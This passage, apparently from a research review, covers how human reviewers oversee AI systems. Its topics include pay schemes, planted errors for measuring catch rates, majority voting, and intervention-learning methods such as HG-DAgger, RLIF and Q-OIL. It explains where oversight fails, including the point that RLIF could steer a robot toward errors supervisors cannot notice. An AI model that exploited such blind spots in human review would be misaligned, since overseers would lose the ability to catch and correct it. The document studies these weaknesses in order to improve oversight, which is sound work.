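This is highest when e = Rp. The table shows what the company must pay for half effort, in units where full effort on one task costs the reviewer 0.5.

| Error rate p | Reward R for half effort | Expected pay per task | Errors caught per 10,000 tasks |
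|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 5 |

When the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who does nothing still earns 49.50 per task. Working at half effort raises that by only 0.25, so nearly all of the reviewer's pay is for the AI's work.

Yin and colleagues proved that this happens under any linear scheme, meaning one that pays a fixed amount per correct output, including schemes that check only a random sample. To sustain a given level of effort from someone who is neutral about risk, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort. More complicated schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, don't escape the problem either. Under any scheme based only on accuracy, expected pay must be at least

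μ⁻¹(C ln(1/p)),

where μ(w) is the value the reviewer places on an amount of money w, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. This bound also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but it can grow much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas 1/p rises a hundredfold.

The second theorem assumes that payments are never negative, so a company might try to get around it with fines. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 for each escaped error would also produce half effort, and would cost the reviewer only 0.25 per task on average. But if base pay were 0.5 per task, a single escaped error would cancel the pay for 100 tasks. Few people would accept that, and many employers couldn't legally impose it.

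The proof also requires one pay rule that works at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate p can design a rule for it. At 1%, it could offer a prize of 82 for an error-free batch of 100 outputs. A risk-neutral reviewer would again choose half effort, for an expected payment of about 0.5 per task. At 0.1%, a prize of 824 for an error-free batch of 1,000 would do the same. But reviewers who made the intended effort would still lose the prize about 39% of the time. The company would also have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do.

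### Paying people to find planted errors

A company that plants errors to measure the catch rate can also pay reviewers for finding them. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the company plants an error in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. Reviewers know the share and the bonus but not which tasks contain a planted error, so they have a reason to read them all. They choose the effort at which

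ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′(e) is the extra catch rate from a little more effort and c′(e) is its extra cost. The AI's own error rate p doesn't appear in this condition.

In the simple case above, effort e equals the planting rate ρ times the bonus b. If the company plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one found, reviewers make half effort, however reliable the AI becomes. They find half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task, compared with nearly 500 under accuracy pay at an error rate of 0.1%. The company could instead plant errors in 1% of tasks and pay 50 for each one found, at the same average cost, though reviewers who dislike risk would want more. The company also has to pay base wages and the cost of preparing the planted errors.

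Yin and colleagues assume that the reviewer has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. If the reviewer only approves or refuses actions, the scheme needs a change, because someone could earn 0.5 per task by refusing every command without reading it. Deducting about 0.53 for each sound command refused would cancel that gain.

Reviewers' attention may not be worth buying even when it becomes cheaper. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer working at half effort catches about one real error per 2,000 tasks, so the company pays roughly 500 in bonuses for each real error caught. If a missed error does less than 500 in harm, the company should buy less effort or none.

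*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a threshold error rate above which checking an AI's drafts is worthwhile. In one example, a reviewer takes an average of five minutes to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the drafts contain an error. The threshold depends on Lijo's assumption that the chance of still missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below the threshold, a company would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

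### When reviewers can recognize the planted errors

The bonus gives reviewers no reason to read a task if they can tell it contains no planted error. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest planting real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected. A company can produce altered outputs in larger numbers, but reviewers may learn to spot the alterations. This matters less in work such as proofreading, where reviewers usually have to read the text carefully to notice an error.

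If reviewers have only a suspicion, their effort depends on how likely they think an ordinary task is to contain a planted error. In the simple case, a reviewer who puts the chance at 4% instead of 5% makes an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

If reviewers recognize some planted errors, the company can also overestimate how many real errors they catch. Suppose half of the planted errors contain a giveaway, such as an odd file name. Reviewers give those tasks full effort and catch every planted error in them. Only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks contain a planted error, so reviewers give them an effort of 0.26. The company measures a catch rate of 63% on planted errors, but reviewers catch only 26% of real ones.

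Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on a survey about the 2020 US election and on measurements of proteins. An AI predicted an answer for each item, and reviewers corrected some of the answers so that researchers could estimate an overall figure. Planting errors cut the money needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% for the survey and about 70% for the proteins. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when reviewers were 20% less likely than intended to suspect an ordinary task, or responded to money only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected.

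However, the reviewers in these experiments were simulated, and they chose their effort by the same kind of formula that the researchers used to design the scheme. The savings are what would happen if people behaved roughly as the formula assumes, but the experiments can't show whether they do.

### How people responded to bonuses

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. One group earned £0.06 for any correct answer. The others earned £0.03 for any correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen it themselves. Some were offered a flat bonus of £0.03 on every photograph, and the rest a targeted bonus of £0.06 only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

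| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct final answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses clearly changed how people worked, but some of the apparent independence was false. Participants said they had chosen to answer alone even when they agreed with the AI, because that earned the bonus. A company that pays coding-agent reviewers for opening a command's details might similarly find that reviewers open the details without reading them.

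The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 60 people per group are too few to distinguish a change that small from chance. Both bonuses also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on photographs where the AI was better than people. The targeted bonus increased mental workload, and people who received it finished about two fewer photographs than those without a bonus.

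Tying a bonus to low-confidence outputs could still work well if the AI's confidence is low where it is weak. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. But such a bonus gives reviewers no extra reason to look for errors in outputs that the AI presents with high confidence. Planted errors can give them a reason to check those outputs too, if the company plants some there.

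### Making errors less rare for the reviewer

Planted errors can help even without a bonus. Airport X-ray screeners have long worked with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real bag. After the screener decides, the system shows that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore learn about misses they would rarely hear about in ordinary work, and they see threats more often than real passengers bring them.

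Planting errors makes them more frequent, which should counteract the prevalence effect. The ideal reviewer described earlier has a sensitivity of 2 and treats misses and false interventions as equally bad. If the AI errs in 1% of tasks, and the company plants enough errors that one task in ten contains one, a reviewer who adjusts to the new rate will catch 46% of errors instead of 10%. In 10,000 ordinary tasks, the reviewer will catch about 36 more real errors but also refuse about 170 more sound outputs. This is worthwhile if a miss does at least five times as much harm as a needless refusal.

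Training with failures may also reduce complacency. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did, though not all of it. High complacency was associated with accepting false advice, but some complacent participants did not accept it. Because the sample was small, the experiment is better evidence that such training can help than of how much it helps or how long the effect lasts.

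*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue. Rotation could help with the decline in attention over time on a task (vigilance decrement), but a fresh reviewer who expects no errors and gains nothing by finding one may still skim.

### Changing the feedback in a real labelling operation

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested more frequent targets with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. They looked for blast cells, which the instructions for an earlier study described as cancerous, among ordinary white blood cells.

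Two thirds of the images were the real work, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers. Participants received feedback on those, and their scores on them determined who won prizes of up to $30. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for half of the groups, as in the real work, and 50% for the rest. Within each condition, one group answered yes or no, and another gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

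When blasts made up 20% of the test images with feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of other cells. When blasts made up 50%, individuals missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error became much more balanced. The real work was the same, so the company could change how people judged it just by changing the test images.

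Balanced feedback raised the share of blasts across all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, so they may have responded either to the feedback itself or to seeing more blasts. A company can use the method without knowing which explanation is right, but it would need to know before replacing the extra targets with, say, a weekly report on missed errors.

The experiment's rare target also appeared more often than a reliable AI makes mistakes. To give reviewers of a coding agent the same balanced feedback, a company would have to make one command in six a planted error. Few developers would tolerate that, so the company might use this mixture in a short training session rather than all day.

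### Correcting people's probabilities

Answers in the form of probabilities gave Epping and colleagues a way to correct the remaining bias. If x is the stated probability that a cell is a blast, the corrected probability x′ satisfies

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = α ln(x/(1 − x)) + β.

The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a stated probability of 35% becomes 59%, which changes the answer from "probably not a blast" to "probably a blast".

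They corrected each person's answers separately, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and then corrected the averages. The results below are for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

| Source of the label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected individually | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no majority | 28% | Below about 3% |
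| Nine people, corrected individually and averaged | About 55% | Below about 3% |
| The same averages, corrected again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting only the individual answers made the problem of missed blasts worse. Each person saw a modest number of test images, and when blasts are rare, a cautious probability for an uncertain image will often be below 50%. The average of nine such answers stays low even when the answers together are good evidence of a blast. Roughly three quarters of the images with an average of about 29% to 43% were blasts. The second correction raised many of these averages above 50%.

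This method needs test images that resemble the real work. If half of the test images are blasts but only a fifth of the real ones are, a correction fitted to the test images may overestimate the probability that a real image is a blast. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items with known answers, one with the natural share of targets for measuring performance and another with more targets for training and feedback.

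The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on the labels and tested the networks against the true answers. The networks mostly repeated the reviewers' pattern of errors. Those trained on yes-or-no majority labels from the 20% feedback group missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels missed. Within that group, the networks trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. Balanced feedback also led to networks with fewer misses and more false alarms. Every network's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on, so a model's confidence needs checking even when its labels are good.

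### Why a majority vote can make misses worse

Hiring more reviewers may seem a simple remedy for inattention, but a majority vote helps only if each reviewer is more likely than not to catch an error. With three independent reviewers who each have a catch rate of q, the majority catches a share

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

The first term is the chance that all three catch the error, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors, the majority catches 90%. If each catches 40%, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of seven catches 29%. Adding reviewers makes the result worse in the second case because each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it.

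In data from an earlier experiment with students, Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them and majorities of seven missed even more. At less extreme rates, where individuals caught more than half, larger groups usually did better.

A company can instead stop an action if even one reviewer objects. The table compares the rules for three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors and reject 5% of sound actions.

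| Rule | Errors caught | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 5% |
| Two of three must object | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three can object | 78% | 14% |

The last rule is better for an action that could delete a database, but it would make routine work tedious. The table's figures also hold only if reviewers miss different errors. If errors are so rare that all reviewers become more reluctant to object, or if the same misleading prompt fools them all, extra reviewers will catch fewer errors than the table shows.

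### Would a worse AI keep people more engaged?

If accurate AI makes people inattentive, a company could deliberately use a less accurate model. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international skills survey that included test scores, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

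Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. All the recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Score including confidence, from 1 to 10 | Time per application |
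|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 s |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 s |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 s |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 s |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI. They also scored higher on the measure that rewards confidence in correct decisions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p-values of 0.05 to 0.06). The difference in the share of correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

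The extra time is good evidence that people work harder when they know their AI is less reliable. It's less clear that inattention explains why recruiters with the better AI did so poorly. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Their larger problem was overriding correct advice, and even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy that way.

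The experiment is therefore a weak argument for making an AI worse, though it does show that adding a reviewer can lower accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. A company that wants reviewers to see more errors would do better to plant them, because it knows where the planted errors are and can remove them afterwards. With a worse AI, it would have to rely on the same imperfect reviewers to catch the extra errors.

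### What planted errors can damage

Planted errors can make reviewers distrust an AI that is usually right. Reviewers who keep finding them may judge the AI by its worst outputs and start changing its correct ones. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did this even without planted errors. The company should tell reviewers what share of the errors were planted and report the AI's real error rate separately.

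Reviewers may also stop trusting the company. A developer who discovers a fake command in an important project may feel tricked and wonder what else is fake. But the company can announce the scheme and hide only where the errors are, since the bonus works only if people know that planted errors exist. Revealing each planted error immediately after the reviewer's decision, as airport systems do, also keeps reviewers from wasting time investigating it.

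Planted errors can distort the review log if it is later used to train an AI. Suppose an AI makes errors in 0.1% of 10,000 tasks, the company plants errors in 5% of them, and reviewers catch half of all errors. The log then contains about 250 corrections of planted errors and only five of real ones, so a system trained on it would learn mainly from mistakes the company invented. The system might also learn to copy the 250 or so planted errors that reviewers approved.

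Every planted item needs a label that stays with it when the company copies or summarizes the data. Yin and colleagues leave planted items out when they estimate results from reviewers' corrections. To estimate the total number of real errors in the same way, a company would divide the number that reviewers corrected by the product of the share of tasks they reviewed, the share without planted errors and the catch rate.

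Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 tasks, 5% of the tasks contain planted errors, and the AI errs in 1% of cases. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they correct about 48 real ones, and the company estimates that the AI made 48/(0.95 × 0.5), or about 100, errors. But if reviewers recognize half of the planted errors by a giveaway, as in the earlier example, they correct only about 24 real errors while the company measures a catch rate of 63%. The company would then estimate about 41 AI errors instead of 100.

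## Training a system on human takeovers

After a company removes every planted error from its log, it still has to decide how to interpret the remaining takeovers and the long stretches in which nobody stepped in. Training methods differ in which of these they use, and the two change in opposite ways as the system improves.

### What the log contains as errors become rare

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions and people needlessly intervene in 0.1% of the correct ones (f = 0.1%). The table shows how the log changes as the error rate p falls. The catch rates q are close to those of Yan's participants (60%) and Anthropic's testers (14%), but the value of f is invented.

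| Error rate p | Catch rate q | True corrections | Needless interventions | Errors met with silence | Share of corrections that are justified | Error rate among silent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 600 | 9 | 400 | 98.5% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 14 | 9.9 | 86 | 59% | 0.86% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 1.4 | 10 | 8.6 | 12% | 0.09% |

The share of corrections that are justified is

pq/(pq + (1 − p)f),

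and the error rate among actions met with silence is

p(1 − q)/(1 − pq − (1 − p)f).

In the last row, needless interventions outnumber true corrections by about seven to one. Needless interventions become the majority once the error rate falls below f/(q + f), which is about 0.7% for these values of q and f.

Over the same period, silence becomes a more reliable sign that an action was right. In the last row, fewer than one in 1,000 of the actions people left alone is wrong. But silence is still a poor guide to the errors that remain. In the middle row, people left alone 86 of the system's 100 errors, which are therefore logged as approved. A system trained to copy whatever people left alone will be trained to repeat those 86 errors.

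The log still contains a usable signal if the same error recurs. People step in on 14% of errors and 0.1% of sound actions, so they are 140 times as likely to intervene on an error. If the system repeats one mistake ten times, the chance of at least one correction is 78%, compared with 1% for ten repeats of a sound action. A method that compares intervention rates across kinds of action could therefore find the mistake. This works only if people miss errors more or less at random, because a kind of error they always overlook draws no interventions, however often it recurs.

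If f falls along with q, as it does when reviewers demand stronger evidence before objecting, the table understates the share of corrections that are justified. If f fell in the same proportion as q, 86% of corrections would be justified at an error rate of 1% and 38% at 0.1%, so most corrections in the last row would still be mistaken.

### From DAgger to HG-DAgger

When a robot only copies recorded demonstrations, a small mistake can take it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger mistake. In theory, the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

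DAgger reduces this to growth in proportion to the task's length, because the expert labels every situation the robot gets into and the robot retrains on all the labels collected so far. DAgger requires the expert to act well but assumes nothing about when people step in, because the expert doesn't decide when to give labels. A bored expert may give bad labels, but the training never treats a lack of intervention as approval.

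Human experts find this kind of labelling hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by seeing the effects of their actions, but in pure DAgger the robot never carries out those actions. If control instead switches at random between the person and the robot, the person experiences something like a delay in the steering and may over-correct.

In HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the robot enters a situation that looks unsafe, keeps control without interruption, and hands it back once the robot is safe again. The method adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data. It therefore assumes that people recognize danger quickly and act well once they have full control. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't suit tasks in which the expert can't react quickly.

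The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Every method started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and received at most 2,000 new labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. The driver supplied fewer than 2,000 labels in HG-DAgger's last round because the car was avoiding trouble without help.

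HG-DAgger doesn't train on the stretches when the human leaves the robot in control, so missed errors don't directly corrupt its data. Its weakness is that the data gets worse when a smaller share of the corrections is justified. It also learns a warning threshold by averaging the robot's uncertainty at the last quarter of takeovers, because these involve the most mature version of the system. If the driver has become slower to take over by then, the situation may be worse at each takeover, and the threshold would be too high.

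### Learning from the moments before a takeover

A robot that learns only from recoveries may become good at escaping danger without learning to stay out of it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, therefore also used the robot's own actions. Their method sorts the log into three groups:

- **Good enough:** what the robot did while the person left it alone.
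- **Bad:** the robot's last few actions before the takeover.
- **To be copied:** what the person did after taking over.

The robot learns a cost for each action in each situation. This cost must be below a threshold for good-enough actions and above it for bad ones, and the person's action must have a lower cost than any alternative in the same situation. The method assumes that people step in as soon as, and only when, the robot leaves the region they consider good enough, and that they recover almost perfectly.

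Spencer and colleagues compared their new method with HG-DAgger by teaching a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger needed fewer human actions to stop crashing (223, compared with 311 for the new method), but its final driving was about 60% jerkier. It had learned mostly from sudden recoveries, while the new method had also learned from the smooth stretches when the driver didn't intervene.

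They also varied the supervisor in simulation. A supervisor who stepped in at the slightest fault spent a lot of effort and prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, while one who almost never stepped in gave the car too little feedback to learn. In another driving game, a supervisor that judged similar situations inconsistently limited how well the car could do. These simulated supervisors were passive or inconsistent throughout, so the experiments didn't test one who starts out careful and becomes passive or inconsistent over time, but they suggest why that change would matter. In the middle row of the 10,000-action example, nearly all of the 86 missed errors would enter the training data as actions that were good enough.

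*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a softer version of the same idea. The robot copies four classes of action with different weights. Human interventions receive half of the total weight, however few there are, and demonstrations keep their share of the data. The 15 robot actions before each takeover receive no weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot's other actions receive what is left. The method therefore depends on people acting well and stepping in about two seconds after the robot starts to go wrong.

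After three rounds, Sirius had a higher success rate than the other methods on two simulated and two real tasks, such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods, and the operator's share of the work fell each round. But each task had only one operator, who had to watch constantly, and the operator and robot together completed the task every time. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when the operator lets failures through.

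One of two Sirius settings that could cause trouble as a system becomes more reliable is the window of 15 actions it discards before each takeover. If the operator's reaction time rises from two seconds to four, the robot takes about 30 bad actions before the takeover, and Sirius treats the first 15 as ordinary behaviour to copy. The company would have to keep measuring reaction time and adjust the window.

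The other setting gives interventions a fixed half of the total training weight. In the last row of the 10,000-action example, 88% of interventions are needless, so the needless ones would receive about 44% of the total weight. If the company keeps its old data and pools all three rows, needless interventions make up only 4.5% of all interventions and receive about 2% of the weight. But most of the pooled interventions concern errors that the system no longer makes.

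### Learning only from when people step in

People often notice a mistake more easily than they can fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

RLIF uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which lead to the highest total reward. The action just before an intervention earns −1 and every other action earns 0, so the robot learns to avoid actions that make people step in. The person's corrections don't have to be good, because RLIF assumes only that people are more likely to step in when the robot's action is worse than it should be.

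Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors. In a typical setting, the supervisor had a 95% chance of stepping in when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, and a 5% chance otherwise. One task was to rotate a pen with a robotic hand. With a supervisor whose skill was about 10% of the reference level, RLIF scored 64 out of 100 and HG-DAgger scored 29. When the supervisor stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored 28, so nearly all of its advantage came from the timing of the interventions. On a real robot with a human supervisor, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a tightly fitting peg and succeeded in every test.

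A supervisor with q = 95% and f = 5% is much more attentive than most of the people described so far. If supervisors miss more errors, RLIF would push the robot towards the errors they can't see. An error that people catch 14% of the time carries an average penalty of 0.14, and a sound action carries an average penalty of 0.001 if f is 0.1%. An error that nobody notices carries no penalty, so the robot does slightly better by making that error than by acting correctly.

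The table compares the assumptions, including those of Q-OIL, a newer method.

| Method | When people step in | How well they act | How training treats silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | They label every situation | Almost perfectly | There is none |
| HG-DAgger | Promptly, when the robot becomes unsafe | Well, once in full control | Leaves it out |
| Expert intervention learning | As soon as the robot is no longer good enough | Almost perfectly | As proof that the action was good enough |
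| Sirius | About two seconds after the robot goes wrong | Well | As ordinary behaviour to copy, with less weight |
| RLIF | More often when the robot's action is worse | No assumption | As no penalty |
| Q-OIL | When progress stalls | Helpfully but imperfectly | As no bonus; a separate reward measures success |

### How eight people actually stepped in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse when the robot was failing or making too little progress. They were in control for about a fifth of the steps.

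The researchers separately trained a strong policy (the rule that selects a robot's actions) for each task. They used it to estimate how close any action brought the robot to success, so they could score both the robot's actions and people's.

People took over after the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed, not in response to single bad actions. The researchers estimated that the robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A method that attributes a takeover to the robot's last action may therefore pick the wrong one. For example, if the robot gripped an object badly and then struggled for several seconds, the grip caused the takeover.

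A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the quality of single actions, but neither was precise, and much of what makes people step in remains unexplained. When the progress model predicted an intervention, it was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other model and 8.4% for random guesses at the true rate of intervention. The progress model found 61% of the actual interventions.

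The corrections were also far from ideal. For each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many more steps the robot would need to finish the task, then divided that by the number it would need after the best action. This ratio is 1 for a perfect action, and it averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success when the person let go than when they took over. Depending on the participant or task, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

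Some of this reflects the situations in which people took over. A person who takes over a stuck robot starts from a worse position than one who demonstrates the task from the beginning, and has to work out what went wrong. Participants also couldn't rotate the gripper. Not all of the 30% to 48% of corrections in which the robot's action was at least as good were needless, because a robot that has made no progress for several seconds may need help even if its next movement is sensible.

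By the end of training, the robot's own choice in a given situation generally scored at least as high as the person's correction. People and the robot each completed about 70% to 80% of tasks, so the researchers think they often solved them differently, for example by gripping an object from the left or the right. Correcting the robot towards gripping from the left does not help if it has nearly mastered gripping from the right. However, the scores came from a policy that had also learned by reinforcement learning, so they may be biased towards the robot's style of solution.

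### Q-OIL's separate critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Q-OIL gives each step under human control a small bonus, b, in addition to the reward for completing the task. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try what the person did, and the task reward determines whether it keeps doing it.

The robot could learn to get stuck. Reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, and a failure is followed by a takeover in which each step earns a bonus. Suppose each step under human control earns 0.1, completing the task earns 1, and rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay. A ten-step takeover could then add up to 0.95 to the estimated value of the mistake that caused it, nearly as much as the reward for completing the task.

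Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. They learn to predict these amounts:

- **Task critic:** r + γQ(s′, a′)
- **Optimistic critic:** r + b + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount for delay, and Q(s′, a′) is the task critic's estimate for the next situation and the robot's next action. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate of future reward, which excludes bonuses. A bonus during a takeover therefore doesn't raise the score of the mistake that preceded it. The robot chooses actions that the optimistic critic scores highly, and also copies people's corrections to a small degree.

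In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus fiftyfold. Without separate critics, it fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL performed best and needed the fewest interventions. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model on two tasks that require two arms.

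| Task | Method | Completed the full task | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |
| | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |

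The difference on the backpack task is too large to be luck in the trials, though it may be based on a single training run of each method. The coffee result could be chance, since each method had only ten trials.

RLIF did well in Luo and colleagues' own tests but failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed in the 48-run comparison. This may be because Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisors responded to each bad action, while real people wait until progress stalls. RLIF might also have done better with more steps. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated supervisors who corrected perfectly, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on how poor the corrections are.

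Q-OIL doesn't count a lack of intervention as approval, which should make it less vulnerable to errors that people miss. But it needs a separate signal of whether the task succeeded. On one of the real tasks, that signal came from an image classifier that detected whether a pen was in the bowl. For a coding agent, it could come from the project's tests, but code with an error that both the tests and the reviewer missed would still count as a success.

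### Less attention or a better learner

Human correction can lose value during training in two ways. The person may pay less attention, and so catch a smaller share of errors and take over later. Or the robot may become more skilled than the person, who still notices trouble but whose corrections are no better than what the robot would have done. The two are easy to confuse because people may intervene less in both cases.

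Q-OIL's participants were watching a robot that often failed, and the researchers didn't measure whether their attention declined. The progress model they built to simulate supervisors has fixed intervention probabilities, so without changes it can't be used to test how well a method works as supervisors become less attentive.

The remedies also differ, because restoring the supervisor's attention won't help if the robot already performs better than an attentive supervisor. In that case, the company can keep using the takeovers as evidence of where things go wrong but stop training the robot to copy them. It should still keep the supervisor, because a robot that is better on average can fail in rare situations that a person would handle easily.

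A company can check whether a takeover was needed by replaying it in a simulator. It runs the task twice from the moment the person stepped in, once with the robot left in control and once with the person's actions. If the robot would have finished sooner alone, the correction wasn't needed. The company can then plant errors to test whether people still notice them.

No published study appears to have followed one person's catch rate while a robot's policy improved. Several have recorded how often people intervened:

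- *I3L* (2026) followed three operators through three rounds of teaching a robot to hang up mugs, with 25 attempts per round. The cumulative share of time each spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%.
- In a user study in *MILE* (2025), which presents a method that learns from both interventions and their absence, people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time throughout, even though the policy was updated with their corrections.
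- *ALOE* (2026) reports that a supervisor intervened often at first and less as the policy improved.

*I3L*'s figures understate the decline in human control because each total includes the earlier rounds. If the rounds were equally long, the operators were in control for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds. But without a count of missed errors, it is unclear how much of the decline came from a better robot and how much from less attentive operators. If every intervention corrected a real error, a fall from 16% to 10% could mean that the error rate fell from 20% to 12.5% while the operator kept catching 80% of errors, or that the error rate stayed at 20% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%.

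The gap matters because intervention learning is very demanding for the supervisor. Ablett and colleagues noted that the supervisor has to stay vigilant for an unknown number of attempts until the robot is good enough.

### Corrections in large robot models

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Companies first train these models on demonstrations, then improve them with practice and corrections.

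The company Physical Intelligence did this for a model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how people label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and each action is labeled "positive" or "negative" depending on whether it improves on that prediction. The model trains on actions with both labels, and when it performs a task it is instructed to act in the positive way.

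The method skips this assessment for human corrections and always labels them positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the task. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and on the robot's own practice for finer points such as speed. The full method more than doubled hourly completions on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from practice and corrections together, so they don't show that every correction was good enough to be labeled positive.

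This approach handles missing corrections better than bad ones. If nobody steps in and the coffee spills, the attempt counts as a failure and the actions that led to it can receive negative labels. A bad correction, however, keeps its positive label whatever happens next. The company could have the second network assess corrections as it does the robot's own actions, though that network would also make mistakes.

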